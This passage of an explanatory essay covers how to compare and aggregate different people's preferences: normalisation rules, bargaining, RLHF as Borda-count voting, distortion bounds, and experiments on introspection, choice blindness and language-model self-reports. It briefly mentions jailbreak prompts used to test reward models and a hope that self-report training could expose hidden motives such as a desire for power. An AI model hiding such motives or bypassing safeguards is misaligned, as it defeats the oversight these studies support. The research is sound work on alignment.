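| Head count | The fewest people below a threshold | Each person's position relative to a common zero, such as a poverty line |
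| Prioritarian sum | The highest total after giving extra weight to people who have less | Levels, units and a common zero |

Suppose one plan gives Ruth a welfare of 1 and Owen 9, and another gives Ruth 4 and Owen 5. A utilitarian prefers the first because its total is higher, 10 against 9, but maximin favours the second because its worst-off person has 4 instead of 1. If we add 10 to Ruth's welfare under both plans, the first still has the higher total, but maximin now favours it too, because Owen has become the worse off under both. Maximin's choice therefore depends on whether Ruth is worse off than Owen, which makes no difference to a utilitarian.

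Replacing all four numbers with their square roots keeps their order, so maximin still favours the second plan. But the totals become 4 and 4.24, so a utilitarian would now choose the second plan too. Adding up square roots is also one version of the prioritarian rule, so a prioritarian using this version would choose the second plan from the original numbers. If we first added 100 to everyone's welfare, the sums of the roots would be 20.49 and 20.44, and the same prioritarian would choose the first.

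Sen also questions whether utility is the right thing to compare. A utilitarian would give less income to a person who gets less enjoyment from it because of a disability. People who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want little, so a helper who aims to satisfy their wants would think they need little help. Sen would compare people's capability to live well, and the philosopher John Rawls compared resources that are useful whatever one's goals. Both approaches make comparisons easier by giving less weight to what each person wants.

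### Putting everyone on one scale

A *normalisation* is a rule for putting different agents' utility functions on one scale. The oldest is the zero-one rule, which gives each person's worst outcome a 0 and their best a 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that this is the only way to compare people if welfare means getting what one prefers. Sen objected that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as giving each person's worst outcome a 0 and making their utilities add up to 1.

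MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that some normalisations are better than others at giving everyone an equal say. They favour equalising the variance of people's utilities. They mainly discuss how to weigh rival moral theories, but the same mathematics applies to comparing people.

Ruth's and Owen's utilities both already run from 0 to 1, so equalising their ranges changes nothing. A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.9, so Joan should order A. The second rule divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Ruth and 0.406 for Owen. A is then worth 1/0.5 = 2.00 to Ruth and B is worth 0.9/0.406 = 2.22 to Owen, so Joan should order B. The first rule sets *k* at 1 and the second sets it at about 1.23.

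The two rules disagree because Ruth sorts breakfasts into just good and bad, whereas three of the four are about equally good for Owen. When only ranges count, someone with all-or-nothing preferences has a large say in almost every decision. In an extreme case from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and gives a 1% probability to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She could save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she should tell the truth.

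Variance has a drawback of its own, which is that the verdict depends on options nobody can choose.

| Outcomes that Joan counts | Equal ranges: score of A, score of B | Equal standard deviations: score of A, score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 1.00, 0.90 | 2.00, 2.22 |
| A, B and C | 1.00, 0.90 | 2.12, 2.00 |
| A and B | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |

If Joan leaves out the cereal, which the café doesn't have, equalising standard deviations favours the kippers. If she counts only the two available breakfasts, both rules give a tie. Normalisation avoids Arrow's result by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is why its results depend on C and D.

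If we normalise over only the available options, no decision can matter more to one person than to another. Owen's allergy to kippers would count the same as Ruth's mild liking for tea. With three or more people and two options at a time, the rule also becomes majority voting, which can produce cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to normalise over all the choices a person might ever face, weighted by how likely they are. They admit that this is much harder in practice, since hardly anyone knows where a breakfast ranks among everything that could happen to them.

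Choosing a normalisation is therefore an ethical choice, and no fact about breakfast would show that Joan had picked the wrong one. People who defend a particular normalisation may believe that it tracks how much people really care, or may only think that it divides influence fairly.

Both rules also give people a reason to lie. Under equal ranges, Owen can get a tie instead of losing by claiming that toast is as good as pancakes. Under equal standard deviations, Ruth can claim that C and D are both worth 0.5 to her. That lowers her standard deviation to 0.354 and raises A's score to 2.83, which is enough to win. If Owen responds by claiming the same about C and D and giving toast a 1, all four breakfasts score 2.83. If the café then found more pancakes, Joan would no longer know that C is the best breakfast for both of them.

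### Imagining being the other person

Harsanyi and Arrow discussed comparisons based on preferences about being in another person's place. Joan could ask whether she would rather be Ruth, with Ruth's tastes, and go without tea, or be Owen, with Owen's tastes, and be served a kipper. If she can also rank gambles between such positions, her rankings place them all on a single scale, which determines *k*. Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of ending up as anybody would choose whatever gave people the highest average utility.

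But people also differ in these preferences. Suppose Ruth's answers to such questions imply that *k* is 0.8 and Owen's imply that it is 1.5. Joan should then order kippers according to Ruth's answers, but toast according to Owen's. Harsanyi expected such differences to disappear if everyone knew enough about what shapes people's tastes, but it is hard to see why they would. Two people might know everything about the lives of a monk and a racing driver and still disagree about which they would rather be, because they value different things.

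The legal scholar Matthew Adler accepts that this disagreement can last. In one version of his theory, one life counts as better than another only if everyone's informed preferences of this kind agree. That rule leaves many cases undecided, probably including this one. The alternative is to average the answers or vote on them, but Sen notes that this looks like another problem of social choice. If Ruth and Owen supply the answers themselves, each also gains by describing their own disappointment as the worse one to suffer.

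### Evidence from behaviour and the body

Joan might compare how her friends react. Suppose Owen's pulse rises by 20 beats a minute at the thought of kippers, and Ruth's by 10 at the thought of going without tea. This supports Owen's case only if an extra beat indicates the same strength of feeling in both of them, and his pulse may just rise more easily than hers.

The philosopher Christian List argued in 2003 that no amount of evidence about behaviour and physiology can settle on its own how to compare different agents' utilities. He compared the problem to translating an unknown language when several dictionaries fit everything its speakers do. In his view, one can still choose between the possible comparisons without being arbitrary, either by giving certain states of affairs a fixed ethical significance or by assuming a fixed link between something observable and utility. Armstrong and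 Mindermann similarly concluded that inferring what a single agent wants requires an assumption that observation can't supply.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposes such a link in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. His unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, which he treats as equal for everyone. If Ruth can distinguish 20 steps in happiness between her worst breakfast and her best, and Owen can distinguish only 10, then getting the best breakfast instead of the worst would count twice as much for Ruth. Some people will find this obviously right, while others will object that perceiving finer differences is not the same as caring more.

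A person's pulse is harder to fake than a claim about how much something matters to them. Still, once people know which reactions count, they have a reason to display those reactions rather than stay calm.

### Bargaining

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that needs no common scale. Each side has a fallback, the utility it gets if there is no agreement. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

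Suppose Ruth and Owen can agree on a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise. If they don't agree, they get no breakfast, which is worth 0 to each. Ruth's gain is *p* and Owen's is 0.9(1 − *p*). The product of their gains is largest at *p* = 0.5, so they should toss a coin. If we multiply Owen's utilities by ten, every product is ten times as large and the coin toss is still the best choice.

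Suppose Owen has a cereal bar in his bag, worth 0.45 to him. His gain from the lottery falls to 0.9(1 − *p*) − 0.45, and the product of their gains is largest at *p* = 0.25. Ruth's chance of getting tea has halved, although neither of their preferences for tea or kippers has changed. A person with nothing to fall back on does badly for the same reason, however great their need. Owen also gains by pretending to have a cereal bar, or by threatening to do something that would make Ruth's fallback worse.

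The best-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, and produces the same two lotteries here. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes both solutions as normalisations in which each person's weight depends on everyone's utilities. It also notes that under any normalisation that respects the Pareto criterion, someone can sometimes gain by lying about their utilities, unless one person dictates the outcome.

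### Payments

Charging money can discourage exaggeration. Suppose getting A instead of B is worth £6 to Ruth, and getting B instead of A is worth £10 to Owen. Joan asks each of them for a figure, orders what the person with the higher figure wants, and charges that person the lower figure. Owen wins and pays £6. If Ruth had claimed £12, she would have won and paid £10 for something worth £6 to her. Both do best by being honest. Joan can't give the payment to the loser, because Ruth could then raise it from £6 to £9 by claiming £9.

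But a pound doesn't matter equally to everyone. If Owen earns ten times as much as Ruth, and how much a pound matters is inversely proportional to income, his £10 matters as much to him as £1 does to her. By that measure, she wants her breakfast six times as much as he wants his, yet the rule decides in his favour. Joan could scale the bids by income, but she would have to decide how much a pound matters at each income, which is an interpersonal comparison. Scaling would also give Owen a reason to hide what he earns.

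### One reward function for many people

AI developers face Joan's problem with thousands of people at once. The standard method of training language models on people's preferences is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a single reward function to all the comparisons, then train the model further to make high-reward responses more likely. When they fit the reward function, they treat the comparisons as if they all came from one Boltzmann-rational person.

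*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analysed comparisons that depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the annotator's identity. It proved that the fitted reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats another one. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting method in which candidates score points for each rival a voter ranks below them.

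In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who are poor and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention it. But 80% of the comparisons favor responses that leave the information out, so training removes it.

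The Borda count isn't always this far off. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks responses the same way average utility does if people's departures from the average follow the same well-behaved random distribution for every response. When that condition fails, no other method is reliable either. For example, two very different populations could both have 60% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

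| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First population:** utility for the 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| **Second population:** utility for the 60% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

If people always pick the response they prefer, the two populations produce identical data. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.6. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, for a count of 0.7. Training therefore favours Y, which is best for the first population but less than half as good as X for the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method of this kind ranks average utilities wrongly for some population, even with unlimited comparisons.

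The result also depends on what else is in the data. Without Z, X would win with 60% of the comparisons. The annotators who prefer X can also make X win if they all falsely say that they prefer Z to Y, which lowers the Borda count of Y to 0.4.

Other voting rules share this weakness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, when at least three outcomes can win, every rule that always selects a single winner from people's rankings either rewards lying in some cases or makes one person a dictator. One way to avoid this is to choose at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the *random dictatorship* as its main example of a lie-proof method. It picks one person by lot and does what that person wants. Here it would give X 60% of the time and Y 40%, for an average utility of 0.74 in the first population and 0.76 in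 the second. Both are well below the best achievable in each population, but the method avoids the 0.46.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that developers should at least find out where people disagree. Their method estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to bypass a model's safeguards. With one version of the method, scoring each response near the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Scoring this way is a choice about whose objections count, and it resembles maximin.

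### How much average utility is lost

The annotators in the two populations above always picked the response they preferred. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) considers annotators who sometimes pick the response they like less. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and is Boltzmann-rational with the same consistency parameter β. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method that always achieved the highest possible average utility would have a distortion of 1.

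They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited data and many responses to choose from. The proof describes a population in which the data are useless. Take β = 5, and suppose that 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few nearly always vote for the special response, and the many vote against it only slightly more often than chance because they hardly care. The two effects cancel, so every response wins half of its comparisons. Nobody could pick out the special response from such data, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

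Gölz and colleagues also proved that one existing method achieves this bound. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture. It must therefore at least tie with the mixture that is best for average utility. The chance of preferring one response to another is an S-shaped function of the gap in utility, and Gölz and colleagues enclose it between two straight lines. With L = 1/4 and ℓ = (P(best over worst) − 1/2)/β, where P(best over worst) is the chance that someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0, a tie or better implies

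L × (average utility of the method) ≥ ℓ × (best possible average utility)

The distortion is then at most L/ℓ, the same expression as the lower bound. For RLHF, their proof uses the lines twice, so it gives an upper bound of (L/ℓ)².

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, which Nash learning achieves | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
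| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, the true figure for RLHF is at least about β, which is twice the best possible. The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent, because people's errors reveal how strong their preferences are. These figures are ratios, though, so a large one can correspond to a small absolute loss. In the example with the special response, the average utilities are about 0.025 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1.

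The bounds for RLHF in the table apply when training can change the model freely. In practice, developers limit how far it can move from the original model, and Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and almost everyone values a popular response at 1, a tolerable one at 0.1 and a niche one at 0, while one person in 5,000 values the niche response at 1 and the others at 0. The niche response beats the popular one in 0.025% of comparisons, and the tolerable response beats it in 0.022%. If the popular response appears in the comparisons 25,000 times as often as either of the others, this tiny difference gives the niche response a higher reward than the tolerable one. Now suppose the original model almost never produces the popular response and the limit prevents training from changing that. RLHF then chooses the niche response,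 with an average utility of 0.0002, although the tolerable one would give 0.1.

The example requires an enormous mismatch between the responses people compared and those the model would give. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. They studied a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the original model's output. If no response is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that disagreement among users is not usually enough on its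 own to make RLHF break down.

Nash learning doesn't need this condition, because its guarantee holds however the developers sample the comparisons. Sampling also matters for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting one set of scores to many users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that if the site shows some pairs of models much more often than others, the top-ranked model could be far less useful on average than a model below it.

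All of these bounds rely on averaging people's utilities, which is possible because everyone is assumed to have the same β. Choices reveal only β multiplied by the gap in utility. If Owen and Ruth care equally but he answers twice as consistently, a calculation that gives them the same β will therefore treat his preferences as twice as strong as hers. This sets *k* to 2, even though nobody decided that Owen's breakfast matters more.

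## Experiments in which people and language models report what they want

Owen could avoid most of this difficulty by asking Ruth what she wants. The theorems on cheap talk covered the case where she gains by misleading him. The experiments in this section study people with little or no reason to lie, and test whether their honest answers are correct.

Suppose Ruth tells Owen that she buys a certain tea for its flavour. He finds another tea with that flavour, and she doesn't like it. She may have a stable preference that she isn't aware of, perhaps for the smell, in which case Owen should watch what she buys. She may know exactly what she likes but lack the words for it, in which case he can let her try a few teas and point to the one she likes. Or she may have had no settled preference until Owen asked, and formed one while answering. Then there was nothing for him to discover, and the way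 he asks will influence what she says.

### Wrong reasons for real choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case against asking people what they want in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. People also favoured the right-hand side in a similar test with 378 participants and four different nightgowns.

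In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of associated answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

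People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions using general theories about what causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking directly.

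These experiments bear on whether people know what influences them. They give little support to the idea that people know but can't put it into words, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately used mostly verbal influences, and an answer like "it was on the right" is easy to give.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that many of the reasons people gave may have been true. If hints raise the share of people who say Tide from 10% to 20%, half of those who say it would have said it without the hints, perhaps because their mothers did use it.

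*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues, against sceptics, that the shoppers' failure to report the effect of the stockings' position was not a failure of introspection, because position was a cause of their decision process and not a part of it. This objection matters less to a helper, who can be misled either way. The shopper did point to the pair she preferred at that moment. But if she says she liked the knit, and the helper looks for more stockings with that knit, he is acting on a reason that may have had nothing to do with her choice.

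### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they could rarely show that a particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to do that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it.

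People noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at once, and at most 26% counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. They noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different. Their explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones they gave for faces they had really chosen. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others praised features of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn, so they were evidently still giving their original reason. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*.

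Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea on 180 customers of a Swedish supermarket, using jars with a lid at each end and a different product in each half. Customers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and picked one. The experimenter then turned the jars over, so customers got the other product when they tried their choice again and explained it. They detected about a third of the switches, counting cases where they only remarked that the taste or smell had changed. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half. Half of the customers had been told they could take the chosen product home, which Hall and colleagues expected to make them more attentive. It made no difference for jam, and for tea these customers detected fewer switches than the others did, 20% against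 46%.

The basic effect has replicated, though its size varies a good deal.

| Experiment | Switches people noticed |
|---|---|
| Original study, 120 people choosing faces | 13% at once, at most 26% in all |
| Computer version in Singapore | 17% at once |
| 60 people choosing faces | 34% in all for neutral faces, 18% for sad ones |
| 87 adolescents | About 10% at once, over half afterwards |
| Children choosing toys | At least half at once |

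The Singapore figure comes from *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, the sad-face figures from *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, and the figures for adolescents and children from *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

Another explanation, suggested by the gap between what the adolescents reported at once and what they reported afterwards, is that people notice the switch and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people, who chose between photographs on a computer. Each person saw eight switches, and overall they reported 56% of them at once. Afterwards, the experimenters revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing all 30. They identified 84% of the switched pairs and wrongly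 picked only 3% of the others. For the first switch, before anyone had grown suspicious, 10 of the 41 spoke up at once, but 31 identified it later. On average, people's pupils also widened more for switches they hadn't reported than for photographs they had really chosen, which suggests that they noticed many of those switches at the time.

Ten people never reported a switch during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight admitted giving reasons for whatever picture was on the screen. In a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between faces, people also noticed switches without reporting them.

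This doesn't prove that the Swedish shoppers noticed their switches, because Grassi and colleagues used more switches and no sleight of hand, and gave people five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice. But it does show that when people don't mention a switch, that is poor evidence that they missed it. Choice blindness is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that people can't access their preferences or don't have them. A helper could still be misled, though. If Owen hands Ruth the wrong tea and asks what she likes about it, she may give a fluent and convincing answer whether or not she has noticed the mistake.

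### Preferences that depend on the question

Asking people for reasons may also change what they prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts than students who only rated them. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

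Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that people change their minds when they happen to think of a reason that goes against their original feeling. This is the research most relevant to preferences that are hard to put into words. It is hard to describe what makes a jam taste good but easy to say that it is lumpy, so someone who has to give reasons may talk herself into disliking a lumpy jam that she had enjoyed.

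Agreement with experts is a questionable standard, since a student may reasonably like a jam that experts don't. Wilson and colleagues also concede that a preference might be better informed after some reflection. Their own experiment measured students' later satisfaction, which is a fairer standard. Students chose a poster to take home, and three weeks later those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less happy with their choice.

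The best evidence that some preferences don't exist until someone asks about them comes from *preference reversals*, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. One of their bets offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between pairs of bets like these and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

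Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979, but it persisted in their experiments even with real money at stake.

The usual explanation is that choosing between gambles draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing them draws attention to the amount. If so, neither answer reflects a ranking that already existed. Alternatively, people may have a stable preference for the safer bet and just be bad at pricing. Either way, this is a problem for Owen, who used gambles to measure how much Ruth likes coffee. If he had asked her to price the same gambles, he might have concluded that she had the opposite preferences.

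Making a choice can change what people like. In the standard experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up. Critics pointed out in 2010 that this could happen even if nobody's preference changed. A rating is a rough measure, so someone who gives two jams a 6 may slightly prefer one of them. She will tend to choose that jam and to rate it higher next time. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the studies that avoid this flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

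Such changes may not last. In the Singapore experiment, people came to prefer the faces they had been led to believe they chose, but the shift disappeared within days or weeks. Some preferences don't change at all. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012), in *Preference Change through Choice*, doubt that any amount of psychological trickery could make people prefer a death sentence. Preferences that form when people are asked about them are probably most common where the options are close in value or unfamiliar, and a helper who gets those preferences wrong usually does less harm.

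### How accurately people report their own weights

The strongest evidence in favour of asking people what they want comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In three studies with 723 people in total, each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of the studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. After making their choices, participants in all three studies reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

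The reports correlated strongly with the fitted weights, averaging 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes and 0.57 for films. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the reports matched the fitted weights perfectly, apart from the scale, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.) Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had based their choices on a single attribute, so they only had to name it. Without these participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

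The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic. They had some grounds for pessimism, because earlier experiments typically found correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 between the weights people state and the weights their choices reveal, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools. Morris and colleagues argue that many of those experiments underestimated people by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes. Only 40% of their own participants did so, while the rest used shortcuts.

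People knew less about the method they had used. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of three common shortcuts they had taken, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

Observers who saw the same choices and earned money for accuracy estimated the participants' weights less accurately than the participants did. This suggests that participants did not just infer their weights from their past choices, as an outsider would. It also counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that accurate reports come only from general theories about what influences people, although participants may also have drawn on memories and beliefs about themselves that the observers lacked.

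Part of the disagreement between these experiments and the older ones comes from what they tested. Morris and colleagues put every relevant attribute in a table, told people to pay attention to how they chose, and gave them scales for reporting the weights, so nobody had to find the words or discover an influence they hadn't thought of. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would consider irrelevant. People seem to know fairly well how much they care about the things they are deliberately comparing, and much less about what else affects them. Ben Newell and David Shanks also challenge the sceptical side in a 2023 book that Dewey reviews in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, arguing that much of the evidence for unconscious decision-making doesn't replicate.

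Average accuracy is of limited use to someone who has to help one person, because individual participants in Morris and colleagues' studies ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Neither their experience with the type of choice nor how insightful they considered themselves predicted their accuracy. Owen therefore can't infer much from Ruth's confidence that she knows what she wants.

### Asking a language model for its weights

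Experimenters have to estimate a person's weights from choices, but they can train a language model to use weights they have picked themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one type of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Every decision involved five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weight was −60 for floor area and +40 for ceiling height, he would choose a small flat with high ceilings over a large one with low ceilings, other things being equal.

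The models trained on 50 choices by each character but not on the weights behind them. Their later choices followed the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in separate conversations that didn't show the earlier choices, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. Next they trained each model to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, without first training them on those characters' preferences.

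| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, before practice in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

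Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them by common sense, as the first row shows. With practice, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.74, so the share of the variation in the weights that the reports account for rose from about 29% to about 55%.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. A model could use general knowledge about cereals and Jean Valjean both to choose and to describe its choices, without any special access to how it chooses. Practice may have improved the answers partly by teaching the models to turn such knowledge into numbers. Even in the first experiments, Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose in a certain way may have the side effect of training it to describe itself correctly.

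They compare their best results with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, but the two figures measure different things. The figure for people is the average of one correlation per person, calculated across that person's nine attributes, while the figure for models comes from pooling the attributes of all the characters.

Models can sometimes report simpler facts about themselves too. A summary of *Self-Interpretability* mentions models that reported having been trained to take risks, or having used a hint to solve a problem. Plunkett and colleagues hope that training in self-report could eventually help reveal dangerous motives such as a desire for power, but their experiments don't test this. The models were playing characters, so the weights didn't reveal any goals of the models' own, and the models had no incentive to hide those weights. The experiments also covered only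 choices between options with listed attributes, so they don't show whether the training would improve reports about anything else.

### What small choices cannot show about deeper goals

Nearly all of these experiments involve choices that hardly matter to the person making them. Slightly higher stakes have not made people report more switches. Researchers have tried offering free jam or tea, and Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance in a raffle for 50-euro coupons. But choosing a career or a spouse matters far more, and experimenters could not secretly switch the outcome of such a choice.

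The method also makes deeper goals hard to study. Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices from each person to estimate the weights accurately. People choose a profession or decide whether to have children only a few times in their lives, and their circumstances change in between, so researchers usually have no independent estimate to check their reports against. These decisions also rarely come with a table of attributes, and people may prefer not to know or admit what influenced them. Morris and colleagues mention social biases as an example.

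Even with enough choices, it isn't obvious that they should be the standard for judging reports. Suppose Ruth says that a short commute matters most to her when she looks for a flat, but her choices mostly follow the quality of the kitchen. Morris and colleagues would count her report as inaccurate, which is reasonable if the question is how she chose. But Owen wants to know which flat would be better for her, and she may have been right about what she wanted and let the kitchens distract her. Her choices fit both explanations, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. Owen therefore has to assume something about whether her report or her choices are more likely to be wrong before he can use one to correct the other.

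## Experiments on how well people read each other, and at what effort

Owen can also infer what Ruth wants by watching her. People start doing this as babies. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which six- to twelve-month-olds expected a moving shape to take the most efficient route to its goal, even after the layout around it had changed. Adults are good at this too, at least when they can see the whole route and know the possible destinations.

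### Circles in a maze

Baker and colleagues compared their inverse planning model with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched a circle move across a grid with a wall and three possible destinations, A, B and C. The experimenters told them that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of the three. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each destination was. They judged 99 clips, which differed in the route, the position of C and whether the wall had a gap.

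People take into account the routes the alien could have taken. Suppose it goes round the end of the wall and its next steps suit A and B equally well. If the wall is solid, people think A and B are about equally likely. If the wall has a gap that would have been a short cut to B, they rate A nearly twice as likely as B. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if an alien heading for A is about twice as likely to go round the wall as one heading for B.

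In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the full route and then judged which destination the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four journeys to the same place and predicted whether the alien would go straight there from a new starting point or detour through a spot on some of the earlier routes. People expected the detour if the alien had gone far out of its way to reach that spot before, and they became more confident after seeing it do so from several starting points. Owen would likewise expect Ruth to detour past a bakery again if she had done so on her way home from work, from the dentist and from a friend's flat.

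Baker and colleagues tried three versions of their model and a simple rule that considers only the direction of the latest move. The table shows how strongly each one's predictions correlated with people's average ratings.

| What the observer assumes | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alien has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
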